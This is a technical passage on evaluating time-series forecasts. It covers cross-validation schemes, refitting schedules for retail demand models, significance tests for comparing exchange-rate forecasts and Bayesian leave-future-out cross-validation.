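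The machine-learning comparisons date from 2019 and 2020, and Cerqueira and colleagues fitted each model to one series at a time, so their rankings may not carry over to newer models trained on many series. But the problem with a changing series doesn't depend on the model.

### How many folds, and how long a gap

With more folds, each model is fitted to more data. If there are 200 rows, each model is fitted to 100 rows with two folds and 180 with ten. For a linear model with ten coefficients and n fitted rows, the expected squared error is roughly 1 + 10/n times the variance of the noise. That gives 1.100 with two folds and 1.056 with ten, compared with 1.050 for the final model fitted to all 200 rows. Cross-validation with few folds therefore tends to overestimate the error. Schnaubelt cites results that, for independent data, this bias falls as the number of folds rises, and that in linear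 regression the variance of the estimate falls too. With enough data the number of folds hardly matters, because according to *Asymptotics of K-fold cross validation*, the large-sample distribution of the cross-validated error does not depend on that number as long as it stays fixed.

In a blocked design, the number of folds also sets the length of the test block. With ten folds of 20 rows, half of the rows in a typical block lie within five rows of the fitted data. With 40 folds of five rows, every row does. If the errors are correlated, using more folds can therefore make the estimate too optimistic, even though each model is fitted to more data.

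With ten equal sequential blocks and an expanding window, the first model is fitted to 10% of the data and the last to 90%. The average is 50%, whatever the number of blocks. Fitting models to only part of the data probably helps explain why these tests tend to overestimate the error. Starting with a larger first window reduces this bias but leaves fewer blocks to score, which makes the estimate noisier.

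A gap involves a similar compromise. Schnaubelt advises making the gap long enough that observations on either side are independent. If the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.5 and halves with each further period, it is below 0.05 after five periods. If it starts at 0.9 and declines by a tenth each period, it takes 29 periods to fall below 0.05. Gaps of 29 rows on both sides of a 20-row block would leave only 122 of 200 rows for fitting. The bias from dependence would be smaller, but the model would be less accurate than the one the forecaster will use.

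For a model with enough lags, such a long gap probably wastes data, since the condition in Bergmeir and colleagues' argument concerns the correlation of the errors, not of the series. A short gap, roughly as long as the number of lags, seems a reasonable precaution in blocked cross-validation. The case for a gap is weaker in tests that run forward in time. On the real series in Cerqueira and colleagues' journal version, sequential blocks without a gap ranked better than those with one. However, their gap was a whole block, so the result is only weak evidence about a gap of a few observations.

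### Estimating an error and choosing a model

A method can estimate errors badly and still choose the right model. Suppose model A has a true error of 10 and model B has a true error of 11. One method estimates 8 and 9, which are both 2 too low, but it correctly chooses A. Another estimates 10.8 and 10.4, which are much closer to the true errors, but it wrongly chooses B. An error that affects all the candidates equally does not change the choice, while small random errors can reverse it. Schnaubelt therefore recommends low bias for judging how good a model is and low variance for choosing between models.

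The studies of 62 and 174 series measured only how well each method estimates a model's error. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) tested how well ten evaluation methods choose among 50 forecasting models on each of 3,111 series. The methods found the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. But choosing the wrong model reduced accuracy by only 0.28% to 0.58% on average. With 50 candidates, several are likely to be almost as good as the best, so picking one of those instead makes little difference.

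Only the single holdout was clearly worse than the other methods. So when choosing a model, using several test periods seems to matter more than fitting only to data that come before them. The average loss may hide harder cases, such as a choice between two models that respond very differently to a change in the series. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) also warns that strong dependence over time can make cross-validation unreliable for choosing a model.

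If the series is short and apparently stable, and the model's errors are uncorrelated, blocked cross-validation is a sensible choice because it makes better use of the data. For most other forecasting problems, rolling-origin evaluation is safer. It uses less of the data, but each error has a date, so it is easier to spot a model that has recently become worse.

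## Retail sales: how often to refit

Cerqueira and colleagues tried to estimate the error of a model that they fitted once and then left alone for the last 30% of each series. Many businesses instead refit their models whenever new data arrive. An evaluation therefore tests the refitting schedule as well as the model. If the test refits at every origin but a retailer will refit only once a year, the test may make the model look too accurate, because the retailer's parameters will be about six months old on average.

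The forecaster can fit the model once and then only update it, refit it every k periods and update it in between, or refit it at every origin. Updating alone gives the model a lot of new information. The update function described in Nixtla's *Incremental forecasting*, a guide to a widely used forecasting library, recalculates inputs such as last week's sales from the latest observations.

### One model for thousands of products

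Retailers often use global models, fitting one model to many series at once. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten refitting schedules for such models on two data sets. M5 contains daily sales of products in ten Walmart stores, and Zanotti used 28,298 of its series. VN1 contains weekly sales of 15,053 products, mostly from online sellers. The ten models were linear regression, four tree methods and five neural networks. To limit computation, Zanotti ran two of them only on the weekly data.

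The test lasted a year, with an expanding window and a new origin every day or week. The models forecast 28 days or 13 weeks ahead. The table shows root mean squared errors, divided by the error on the fitted data of a forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier. The perceptron is a simple neural network, and NHITS is a newer one designed for long horizons.

| Data and model | Refitted weekly | Every 30 days or 4 weeks | Fitted once |
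|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 |
| Daily, LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Daily, perceptron | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Weekly, XGBoost | 1.898 | 1.865 | 1.797 |
| Weekly, perceptron | 1.554 | 1.472 | 1.455 |
| Weekly, NHITS | 1.705 | 1.556 | 1.451 |

The refitting schedule made almost no difference on the daily data. This is plausible because every series had at least two years of history, so another week added less than 1% to the data. The models also received recent sales as inputs whether or not Zanotti refitted them.

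The weekly results are harder to explain. Fitting NHITS once instead of every week reduced its error by 15%, although newer data should not make a model worse. Some of this reduction may be due to chance. Training a neural network usually starts from random values, so two fits to the same data can differ, and the score for the "fitted once" schedule depends on a single fit. Averaging over the 15,053 series doesn't remove this variation, because the same network forecasts all of them. NHITS had an error of 1.460 when refitted every eight weeks, 1.528 every ten weeks and 1.453 every thirteen, which looks more like noise than a benefit of old parameters. Repeating each schedule with several random starts would help show how much of the difference is due to chance.

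Some models also performed so badly on the weekly data that refitting them less often would do little harm, so their results are weak evidence about how often to refit. Linear regression had an error above 7 under every schedule. Two neural networks both had an error of 1.960 under all ten schedules, which suggests that they had learned very little.

Zanotti assumed that demand patterns were stable and left out M5 products with less than two years of data. Refitting probably matters most for new products, whose sales were not in the model's training data. The results are good evidence that a retailer can refit less often for established products in ordinary years, but they are not good evidence for a changing product range.

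### Prediction intervals go out of date sooner

Zanotti also scored the models' prediction intervals, and here rare refitting did more harm. On the daily data, fitting once instead of weekly made the interval score 4% worse for XGBoost and 5% worse for the perceptron. On the weekly data, it made the score 12% worse for an LSTM, a type of neural network.

That network was one of the two whose point error was 1.960 under every schedule. If its point forecasts were equally accurate throughout, the loss probably came from the width of the intervals. Zanotti set the widths using the model's errors in a validation period before the test, and they seem to have stayed fixed until the next refit. Recalculating them from recent errors might recover much of the loss without a refit. Halkiewicz's results on recent errors are consistent with this.

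### Counting the fits and hours

Zanotti's timings include both fitting and forecasting. On the daily data, LightGBM took 44,428 seconds with weekly refitting and 4,256 seconds with a single fit. The year had 337 origins, so weekly refitting required 49 fits, and each of the 48 extra fits took about 14 minutes. Each extra fit of the perceptron took only 2.4 minutes, but its forecasts took almost three hours however often it was refitted.

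These figures give a rough cost for a smaller evaluation with 52 weekly origins, if every fit takes equally long:

| Schedule | Fits | Average age of parameters | Hours, LightGBM | Hours, perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit once and update | 1 | 25.5 weeks | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Refit every 13 weeks | 4 | 6 weeks | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Refit every 4 weeks | 13 | 1.5 weeks | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Refit at every origin | 52 | 0 weeks | 12.2 | 2.5 |

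Refitting less often saves much more time with LightGBM, because fitting takes up most of its computing time. For some Bayesian models, importance sampling can replace many of the refits by reweighting an earlier fit to reflect new data.

Zanotti scaled the timings up to a retailer of Walmart's size, at $3.50 per hour of computing. With daily data, a model would cost on average about $755,000 if refitted weekly, $380,000 if refitted every 30 days and $270,000 if fitted once. Zanotti says monthly refitting cuts costs by about 75%, which is roughly right for the weekly data and for the tree methods on daily data. The average saving on daily data was only about half, because forecasting took up so much of the neural networks' computing time.

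Combining models takes more computing time because each model needs refitting. Averaging LightGBM and the perceptron would take almost 15 hours if both were refitted at every origin, and about four hours if they were refitted every four weeks. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, found that combinations of two or three models were often nearly as accurate as larger ones, and that refitting combinations less often did little harm to point forecasts.

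### Forecasts that keep changing

Refitting can also change a forecast when nothing important has happened. If Monday's forecast for Christmas week is 500 units and Tuesday's is 430, the retailer may have to change an order or a delivery. Researchers measure this instability by comparing forecasts for the same date from successive origins.

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) added 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition to the two retail data sets. Most global models gave more stable point forecasts when refitted less often, but the stability of their intervals on daily data hardly changed. Zanotti recommends refitting every 21 to 30 days for daily data and up to every eight weeks for weekly data.

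Stability is useful only if accuracy doesn't suffer. A forecast of 500 units that never changes is perfectly stable, but it should change if the store closes.

### Models fitted to one series

A model fitted to a single series has far less data, so each new observation matters more. At each review, the forecaster also has to choose the model's form, such as whether it includes a trend, and its parameters.

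In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) tested these decisions separately on large sets of monthly and daily series. Re-estimating some parameters without choosing the model form again could match or beat the accuracy of a full refit at every review, with much less computation.

*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) extended this work to 47,982 monthly series from M4. At each of 36 origins, Katz refitted the parameters of an exponential smoothing model on the latest 36 months and forecast three months ahead. Choosing the model's form every four months instead of every month left the average error unchanged, cut computing time by 72% and made forecasts about 5% more stable. Keeping the initial form throughout raised the error by only 0.9% and cut computing time by 94%.

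When Zanotti fitted exponential smoothing to each M5 series separately, its accuracy fell steadily as refits became rarer. The apparent conflict with Katz's results probably arises because Zanotti either refitted the whole model or left all of it unchanged, whereas Katz refitted the parameters every month. The form of a single-series model can probably stay the same for a long time, while its parameters need refitting more often.

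### A level shift just after a fit

Suppose a product sells exactly 100 units a week until a competitor closes, then 140. A model forecasts next week's sales as the midpoint between the latest week's sales and an estimated mean. Each fit sets the mean to the average of the last eight weeks. There are 52 weekly origins, and the shift happens right after the first fit.

The first forecast is 40 units too low under every schedule. At the next origin, updating halves the error, so the model forecasts 120 and stays 20 units too low until the next refit. With weekly refitting, the estimated mean rises by 5 units a week, and the error disappears once the window contains eight weeks at the new level.

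Over the 52 forecasts, the average error is 2.1 units with weekly refitting, 2.7 with refitting every four weeks, 5.4 with refitting every thirteen weeks and 20.4 with no refitting. Refitting would help less with an expanding window, because the old sales would stay in the average.

The average error also depends on how soon a refit follows the shift. If the next refit comes eight weeks after the shift, the thirteen-week schedule has an average error of 3.5 instead of 5.4. If it comes after only one week, the model is refitted with little data from the new level, and the average is 5.1. Results from a test year with one large shift therefore depend partly on chance. Moving the refitting dates also changed Monahan and da Silva's rankings of air-quality models. Averaging results from tests with different refitting dates would reduce this problem.

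Weekly refitting makes forecasts worse after a temporary change. If sales jump to 180 for one week and then return to 100, a model fitted before the jump soon forecasts accurately again, but weekly refitting adds 5 units of error to each of the next eight forecasts because the jump stays in the average.

Katz found the same contrast in simulated series when varying how often the model's form was chosen. After a permanent level shift, choosing it every month gave the most accurate forecasts. When the data contained occasional outliers, policies that rarely changed the form had errors 8% to 11% lower than monthly selection.

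### Refitting when something changes

A forecaster could refit only when the model seems out of date. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, simulated this over 200 periods, counting both the cost of refitting and the accuracy lost by waiting. When nothing changed, refitting on a fixed schedule led to 47 refits on average and a total cost of 2.77, compared with 0.88 for never refitting. A rule that refitted when new data had moved the parameter estimates unusually far led to 1.4 refits and a total cost of 0.57. When the data did change, this rule's cost was about a third lower on average than the fixed schedule's. But the simulation used a simple regression for which the ideal parameter update was known exactly, so the savings may be smaller in practice.

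Evidence from real series is less encouraging. In the M4 study, Katz found that a classic warning signal, which triggers a new choice of form when recent errors lean too far in one direction, was no more accurate than a fixed calendar with the same number of searches. A rule that compared the current form with alternatives on recent data beat its matching calendar, but only by about 0.1% to 0.2%. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also notes that a detected change in the data does not necessarily mean that refitting will help.

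To test such a rule, the evaluator has to run it inside the rolling evaluation, using only errors known at each origin. The error of a thirteen-week forecast becomes known thirteen weeks later, so a rule based on it will react slowly. Refitting also takes time, and *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model continues to make predictions until the new one is in service. If replacing the model takes a week, the evaluation should use the old parameters for another week.

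### Comparing models on different schedules

Different refitting schedules can make one model look better than another for reasons unrelated to the models. In the level-shift example, the model's average error is 2.1 if the forecaster refits it every week and 5.4 if the forecaster refits it every thirteen weeks. Another model with an average error of 4 would therefore look worse than this one under weekly refitting but better under thirteen-week refitting.

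In Zanotti's weekly data, more refitting was a disadvantage, and comparing models on different refitting schedules could change the winner. When Zanotti refitted both models weekly, NHITS had an error 10% higher than the perceptron's. When Zanotti fitted both only once, they were practically tied. An evaluator who fitted NHITS once but refitted the perceptron every week would conclude that NHITS was 7% more accurate. On the daily data, XGBoost was the most accurate model under all ten schedules, by a wide enough margin that mixing schedules could not have changed the winner.

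To compare the models themselves, an evaluator should refit them all on the same schedule, and preferably repeat the test with several schedules. If the aim is to choose a system for practical use, each model can follow the schedule it would have in practice, provided that the evaluator reports the schedules and the resources they require. The test should then last at least one full refitting cycle, because a model refitted once a year may forecast well in the first three months after a fit and poorly in the last three.

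When one model takes too much compute to refit often, the evaluator can run the other model twice, once on its usual schedule and once on the first model's schedule. Neupane, for example, refitted the statistical models but not the neural networks during the test year. Also running the statistical models with a single fit would have shown how much of their advantage or disadvantage came from refitting.

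## Exchange rates: window length and whether a difference is real

Even two models refitted on the same schedule will almost never have the same average error, so an evaluator has to judge whether the difference is real or due to chance. Economists who study exchange rates have argued about this since the early 1980s, when models that explained past movements well failed to beat a forecast of no change.

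### Three models against no change

After the major currencies began to float in March 1973, economists built structural models, which explain exchange rates by their supposed economic causes. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of these models on the dollar's rate against the German mark, Japanese yen and British pound, and on its trade-weighted average rate against ten currencies.

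All three models use the differences between the two countries in money supply, income and short-term interest rates. The Frenkel–Bilson model assumes that prices adjust immediately. The Dornbusch–Frankel model assumes they adjust slowly and adds expected inflation, and the Hooper–Morton model also adds trade balances. The benchmark was a random walk, here the persistence forecast.

The data covered 100 months, up to June 1981. The first origin was November 1976, after 45 months of data. At each later origin, Meese and Rogoff added the new month to the data, refitted the models and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They call this "rolling regressions", but the description fits an expanding window. The procedure gives 55 one-month forecasts and 44 twelve-month forecasts.

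A structural model needs future values of its explanatory variables, and Meese and Rogoff supplied the values that actually occurred. This is look-ahead leakage, but they did it deliberately to help the models. If the models still lost, the difficulty of forecasting interest rates or money supplies could not be the reason. They otherwise tried to keep future information out, for example by avoiding seasonally adjusted data, because the usual adjustment draws on later months. Revised statistics pose a similar problem.

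The table shows root mean squared errors, roughly in percent, for versions of the models that use price levels instead of money supplies. The original versions gave similar results.

| Dollar against | Months ahead | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
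| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Ten currencies | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Ten currencies | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

No model had a lower error than the random walk in any row, but the random walk also forecast poorly. Its error was 18% for the yen a year ahead.

Knowing the future values of a model's inputs helps only if its coefficients are about right. Suppose a model implies that the exchange rate moves by 0.5% for every 1% change in relative money supplies, when there is actually no effect. A 4% change in relative money supplies then adds 2 percentage points to the forecast error, which a forecaster who assumed no change would have avoided. The result is strong evidence against the estimated models, but they might have done better with cautious guesses about their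 inputs than with the actual values.

Meese and Rogoff also tried purely statistical models, other measures of money and different estimation methods. The random walk still dominated when they started the test two years later or ended it seven months earlier. A few variants beat it. For the yen against the mark, for example, the Dornbusch–Frankel model had an error of 16.0% at twelve months, compared with 19.4% for the random walk. With so many variants, currencies and horizons, a few wins are likely even if no model has a real advantage.

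They did not run a formal significance test. Their main claim hardly needed one, because a model with a higher error than the random walk can't be significantly better. But Rogoff (2008) pointed out in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* that the result did not show that the random walk was better either.

### What later work found

The models may have failed because their coefficients were estimated imprecisely, at first from only 45 months of data. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, tested this by setting the coefficients to a wide range of values from economic theory and earlier research, and estimating only the constant term. The models still failed to beat the random walk at horizons under a year, so imprecise estimates can't be the main explanation. The models seemed to do better at horizons over two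 years, but this was weak evidence because 100 months contain fewer than three separate three-year periods.

A follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), found that the models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s. But looking back on the original result after 25 years, Rogoff concluded that it still held for the major currencies at horizons of one month to one year. The main exceptions were the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars, which tend to move with the world prices of those countries' commodity exports.

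Engel, Mark and West, whose work Rogoff was discussing, argued that the result does not refute the models. An exchange rate depends on what people expect about the distant future, so it can behave almost like a random walk even if the models are right. Rogoff accepts that this may explain why exchange rates are hard to forecast, but it leaves open why the models did badly even with the actual values of their explanatory variables.

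Newer models use the Taylor rule, a formula that relates a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list several studies in which these models predicted exchange rates better than a random walk. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers tested the difference in accuracy and which estimation window they used.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

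Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, introduced what became the standard test. For each origin, the evaluator subtracts one model's loss from the other's, where the loss can be squared error, absolute error or another score. If the average difference over P forecasts is d, the test statistic is

d / √(V / P).

V is the variance of the differences, corrected for autocorrelation. If the models are equally accurate and P is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is then significant at the 5% level.

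The correction matters when forecast periods overlap, because the differences in loss are then usually correlated, like the errors themselves. For a horizon of h periods, let γ₀ be the variance of the differences and γⱼ the covariance between differences j origins apart. Then

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Suppose an evaluator compares two-month forecasts from twelve successive monthly origins. The random walk's squared error minus the model's is 4, 5, 3, 0, −2, −1, 2, 4, 3, 1, −1 and 0. The average is 1.5 in the model's favour, and γ₀ is 4.92. Without the correction, the standard error is √(4.92/12) = 0.64 and the statistic is 2.34, which looks significant. But neighbouring differences tend to be similar, with γ₁ = 2.81, so the corrected V is 4.92 + 2 × 2.81 = 10.54. This raises the standard error to 0.94 and lowers the statistic to 1.60, which is not significant.

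This correction still requires choosing how much weight to give each covariance. A common method gives less weight to covariances at longer lags, which prevents V from becoming negative. If it gives γ₁ half its full weight, the statistic in the example is 1.87. With only twelve forecasts, the normal approximation is unreliable whatever the weights.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that V is often negative in small samples for forecasts several periods ahead. Meese and Rogoff's twelve-month forecasts would be a difficult case, because the formula requires estimating eleven covariances from only 44 overlapping forecasts.

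### When one model contains the other

Many exchange-rate models reduce to a random walk if all their coefficients are zero. Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. If the larger model's extra variables have no effect, the two models make identical forecasts at the true parameter values. The difference in loss is then zero at every origin and has zero variance, so the normal approximation fails. In practice the forecasts do differ, but only because the larger model includes estimates of coefficients whose true value is zero, which makes it less accurate on average.

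Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, describe an adjustment by Clark and West that removes this handicap. Suppose the random walk predicts no change, the larger model predicts a change of f, and the actual change is y. The difference between their squared errors is

y² − (y − f)² = 2yf − f².

If the change y is unpredictable, 2yf averages zero, where f is the larger model's forecast, and the larger model's mean squared error is higher than the random walk's by the average of f². Clark and West therefore subtract that average from the larger model's error and test whether 2yf is positive on average. For example, if y² averages 9 and f² averages 1, the random walk has a mean squared error of 9 and a larger model with no predictive power has 10, which the adjustment reduces to 9.

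The adjusted test checks whether the extra variables contain information, while the original test compares the two models' mean squared errors. Suppose 2yf averages 0.6, so that the extra variables contain some information. With enough data, the adjusted test will be significant, but the larger model's mean squared error is 9 − 0.6 + 1 = 9.4, still worse than the random walk's. A significant Clark–West test therefore does not by itself justify using the larger model for forecasting. Rogoff noticed cases of this kind in Engel, Mark and West's results and wondered whether the adjustment might sometimes be too large.

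Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish between accuracy at the true parameter values and accuracy with estimated parameters. To test the first, they use a bootstrap that generates many artificial series from the smaller model and repeats the comparison on each. If the larger model rarely does as well on these series as it did on the real one, its extra variables probably matter. To test the second, they give the extra variables just enough influence in the artificial series to offset the accuracy lost by estimating their coefficients.

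The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test is simpler and still useful. In Estima's *DMARIANO*, a discussion page for users of a statistics program, Clark writes that the test is conservative for nested models at short horizons. If it rejects equal accuracy in favour of the larger model, that model probably is more accurate.

Models that are not nested can have the same problem. If one model uses interest rates and the other uses trade balances, and neither variable has any effect, both models reduce to the same constant forecast. In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) add a random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic to deal with this.

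### Testing a model together with its window

The length of the estimation window affects which model is best because the model's parameters have to be estimated. Giacomini and White (2006) developed a test that compares forecasting methods as people would use them, including the errors that come from estimating parameters on a sliding window.

Suppose monthly changes in an exchange rate are independent, with a mean of 0.3% and a standard deviation of 3%. The random walk predicts no change, and its mean squared error is 3² + 0.3² = 9.09. A second method predicts the average change over the last R months, and its mean squared error is 9 + 9/R.

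| Window, R | Random walk | Average of last R months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 months | 9.09 | 9.18 |
| 100 months | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| 200 months | 9.09 | 9.045 |

The random walk is more accurate than the other model when the window is short and less accurate when it is long, although the process never changes. The Giacomini–White test compares the two models' errors at the chosen window length. A test at the true parameter values would determine only whether the mean change differs from zero, which it does in every row.

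For someone choosing a forecasting method, the Giacomini–White question is usually more relevant. The test also works for nested models and needs weaker assumptions about the stability of the data. But Clark and McCracken point out that it can't be used with an expanding window, because the estimation error disappears as the window grows. The test also assumes that the estimation window is short relative to the test period.

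### Searching for a favourable window

Researchers have chosen very different window lengths for exchange rates. Rossi and Inoue list studies that used 120 or 216 months and others that used 42 to 104 quarters. A reader usually can't tell whether a researcher tried other windows first and reported only the best result.

Rossi and Inoue simulated this kind of search on series of 200 observations, using several tests at the 5% level. When they tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most significant result, they found a false effect 17.5% to 25.3% of the time. Trying only five windows still gave a false effect more than 13% of the time.

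The evaluator can calculate the test statistic for every window length in a range and compare the largest with a stricter threshold. For windows between 15% and 85% of the data, the threshold for a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test rises from 1.96 to 2.75. Alternatively, the evaluator can average the absolute values of the statistics over all the windows and compare the result with a threshold of 1.74. For the Giacomini–White test, where two methods can be equally good at only one window length, the evaluator uses the smallest statistic instead.

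Searching many windows can also reveal predictability that a single window would miss. Rossi and Inoue applied their method to exchange rates from 1973 to 2008. With a 120-month window, a model based on interest rates significantly outperformed the random walk for Canada and Italy, and one based on the Taylor rule did so for Canada and the United Kingdom. Testing all windows gave stronger evidence for the models, even after correcting for the search. The evidence came mainly from short windows, which suggests the relationships changed over time.

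These results do not prove that the models forecast better in practice. Rossi and Inoue used a test for nested models that, like Clark and West's, can give a significant result even when the larger model has the higher error. They also warn that their method does not correct for searching across countries and models.

### Searching for a favourable split

With an expanding window, the length of the first window determines when the test period begins. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often a researcher would find a false improvement by trying every starting point between 10% and 90% of the data and reporting the best result. With a test at the 5% level, the rate is 15% if the larger model has one extra predictor and nearly 22% if it has five.

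Late starting points carry the greatest risk of false results. Trying only those between 80% and 90% of the data is enough to raise the rate of false results above 10%. One likely reason is that the result can change a lot when the start moves from 80% to 90%, because this removes half of the test period, while moving it from 10% to 20% removes only a ninth. An early start also makes it easier to detect a real improvement.

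Hansen and Timmermann correct for the search by comparing the smallest p-value with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value has to be below about 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. They applied this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. A model based on the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, looked better than a constant forecast only if the test began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction. A model based on dividend yields had a smallest p-value below 0.1%, which is still significant after the correction.

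The correction covers only the search over starting points, but a researcher may also have searched over variables, horizons and scores. Choosing an early starting point in advance avoids part of the problem, and plotting the result for every starting point shows readers how much the choice matters.

### The case for using all the data

Some econometricians doubt that researchers should hold data out at all when they compare models. According to Clark and McCracken's summary, Inoue and Kilian (2004) found that out-of-sample tests are less likely than full-sample tests to detect a real effect. Inoue and Kilian also argued that out-of-sample tests offer no extra protection against false findings from searching through many models, provided that the full-sample tests use appropriate thresholds.

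Testing only on held-out months reduces power. Suppose a series has 100 independent monthly values with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. A one-sided test at the 5% level on all 100 months detects the positive mean 91% of the time. If the researcher tests only the last 50 months, the rate falls to 68%. Holding out those months also doesn't stop the researcher from trying twenty models on them and reporting the best one.

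Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects to others' use of the Diebold–Mariano test to compare models. The test was meant for comparing forecasts, and Diebold argues that simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist for comparing models. BIC, which Marcellino and colleagues used to choose the number of past months in a model, is a full-sample method.

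Hansen and Timmermann (2015) respond that the test would have been much less successful if it applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as survey forecasts, because such data are scarce. This explains why researchers apply the test to models, but it doesn't answer the objection about power.

Clark and McCracken give a stronger reply, which is that out-of-sample tests can detect when a model has stopped predicting well, while a full-sample test that assumes a constant relationship can't. In the example above, suppose the mean is 0.6 in the first 50 months and zero in the last 50. The average is still 0.3, so the full-sample test will usually find an effect, even though it has disappeared. A test on the last 50 months will usually find nothing. Full-sample methods can also test for changes in a relationship, but only if the researcher thinks to look for them.

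To find out whether interest rates affect exchange rates at all, a full-sample test with checks for changes over time makes better use of the data. If a bank has to choose between the random walk and a model that it will refit every month on ten years of data, a rolling evaluation measures the difference in forecast performance that matters to the bank. Diebold's position allows for this use, since *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* accepts that out-of-sample analysis may be useful for learning how well models predicted in the past.

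## Lake Huron and Kyoto cherry blossom: choosing models by predictive likelihood

The exchange-rate studies mostly judged single-number forecasts, whereas a Bayesian model forecasts a whole probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution over the parameter values that seem plausible before any data arrive. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, an updated distribution over those values. The forecast averages over the posterior, so it allows for uncertainty about the parameters as well as noise in the series.

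Testing a Bayesian time-series model at every forecast origin is slow because each refit requires computing a new posterior. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, found a way to skip most of the refits. They tested it on the yearly level of Lake Huron and the cherry blossom date in Kyoto, using the log score to evaluate the forecasts.

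### Why the true distribution scores best

Suppose the next value has the true density p, and a model forecasts the density q. The model's expected log score is the average of log q(y) over outcomes drawn from p. A forecast of p itself would have an expected score higher by

KL = ∫ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] dy,

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1, so

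−KL = ∫ p log(q/p) dy ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) dy ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The two sides are equal only if q and p are the same distribution. A forecaster therefore can't raise the expected score by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty.

If the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a forecast with the right mean but a standard deviation of 2 loses an average of 0.32 in log predictive likelihood per forecast. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it loses 0.81, so overconfidence lowers the score more than the same degree of caution.

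The result holds only on average, so a comparison needs many outcomes. In *Cross-validation FAQ*, Vehtari (2020) recommends the log score for comparing models because it covers the whole distribution, including the tails. But Vehtari advises using a score that suits the application, since the better of two models may still be too inaccurate to use.

### Expected log predictive density

For one-step forecasts of a series with N observations, let L again be the length of the first estimation window, here called the minimum history. The expected log predictive density, or ELPD, is the sum of the expected log scores:

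ELPD = Σ ∫ p_true(ỹ) log p(ỹ | y₁, …, yᵢ) dỹ, for i from L to N − 1.

Here ỹ stands for the possible values of observation i + 1. Nobody knows the true density, so the evaluator replaces the expectation with the value that occurred:

Σ log p(yᵢ₊₁ | y₁, …, yᵢ), for i from L to N − 1.

Bürkner and colleagues call this leave-future-out cross-validation. It is a rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window, a step of one, a refit at every origin and the log score.

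The model's density for the next value averages over the posterior. Software usually represents the posterior by a few thousand random draws of the parameters, produced by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The evaluator calculates the density of the observed value under each draw, averages these densities and then takes the logarithm. For example, if two draws give densities of 0.4 and 0.1, the average density is 0.25 and the log score is −1.39. Averaging the two logarithms instead would give −1.61, which is the score of a different and worse forecast.

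### From one-step scores to the marginal likelihood

By the rules of conditional probability, the joint density of a series is a product of one-step densities:

p(y₁, …, y_N) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_N | y₁, …, y_N₋₁).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log joint density is the sum of the one-step log scores. For a Bayesian model, this joint density is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, so the leave-future-out score with L = 0 is the log marginal likelihood. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor.

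A sum that starts at L = 0 includes a forecast of the first observation from the prior alone. Suppose the data vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and all the observed values lie close to 0. Two analysts centre their priors for the mean on 0, but one uses a standard deviation of 1 and the other uses 100 to express ignorance. The first forecast scores −1.27 with the narrow prior and −5.52 with the wide one. The gap falls to 0.14 at the second observation and to about 0.001 after 20 observations. The two models soon forecast almost identically, but their log marginal likelihoods still differ by more than 4.

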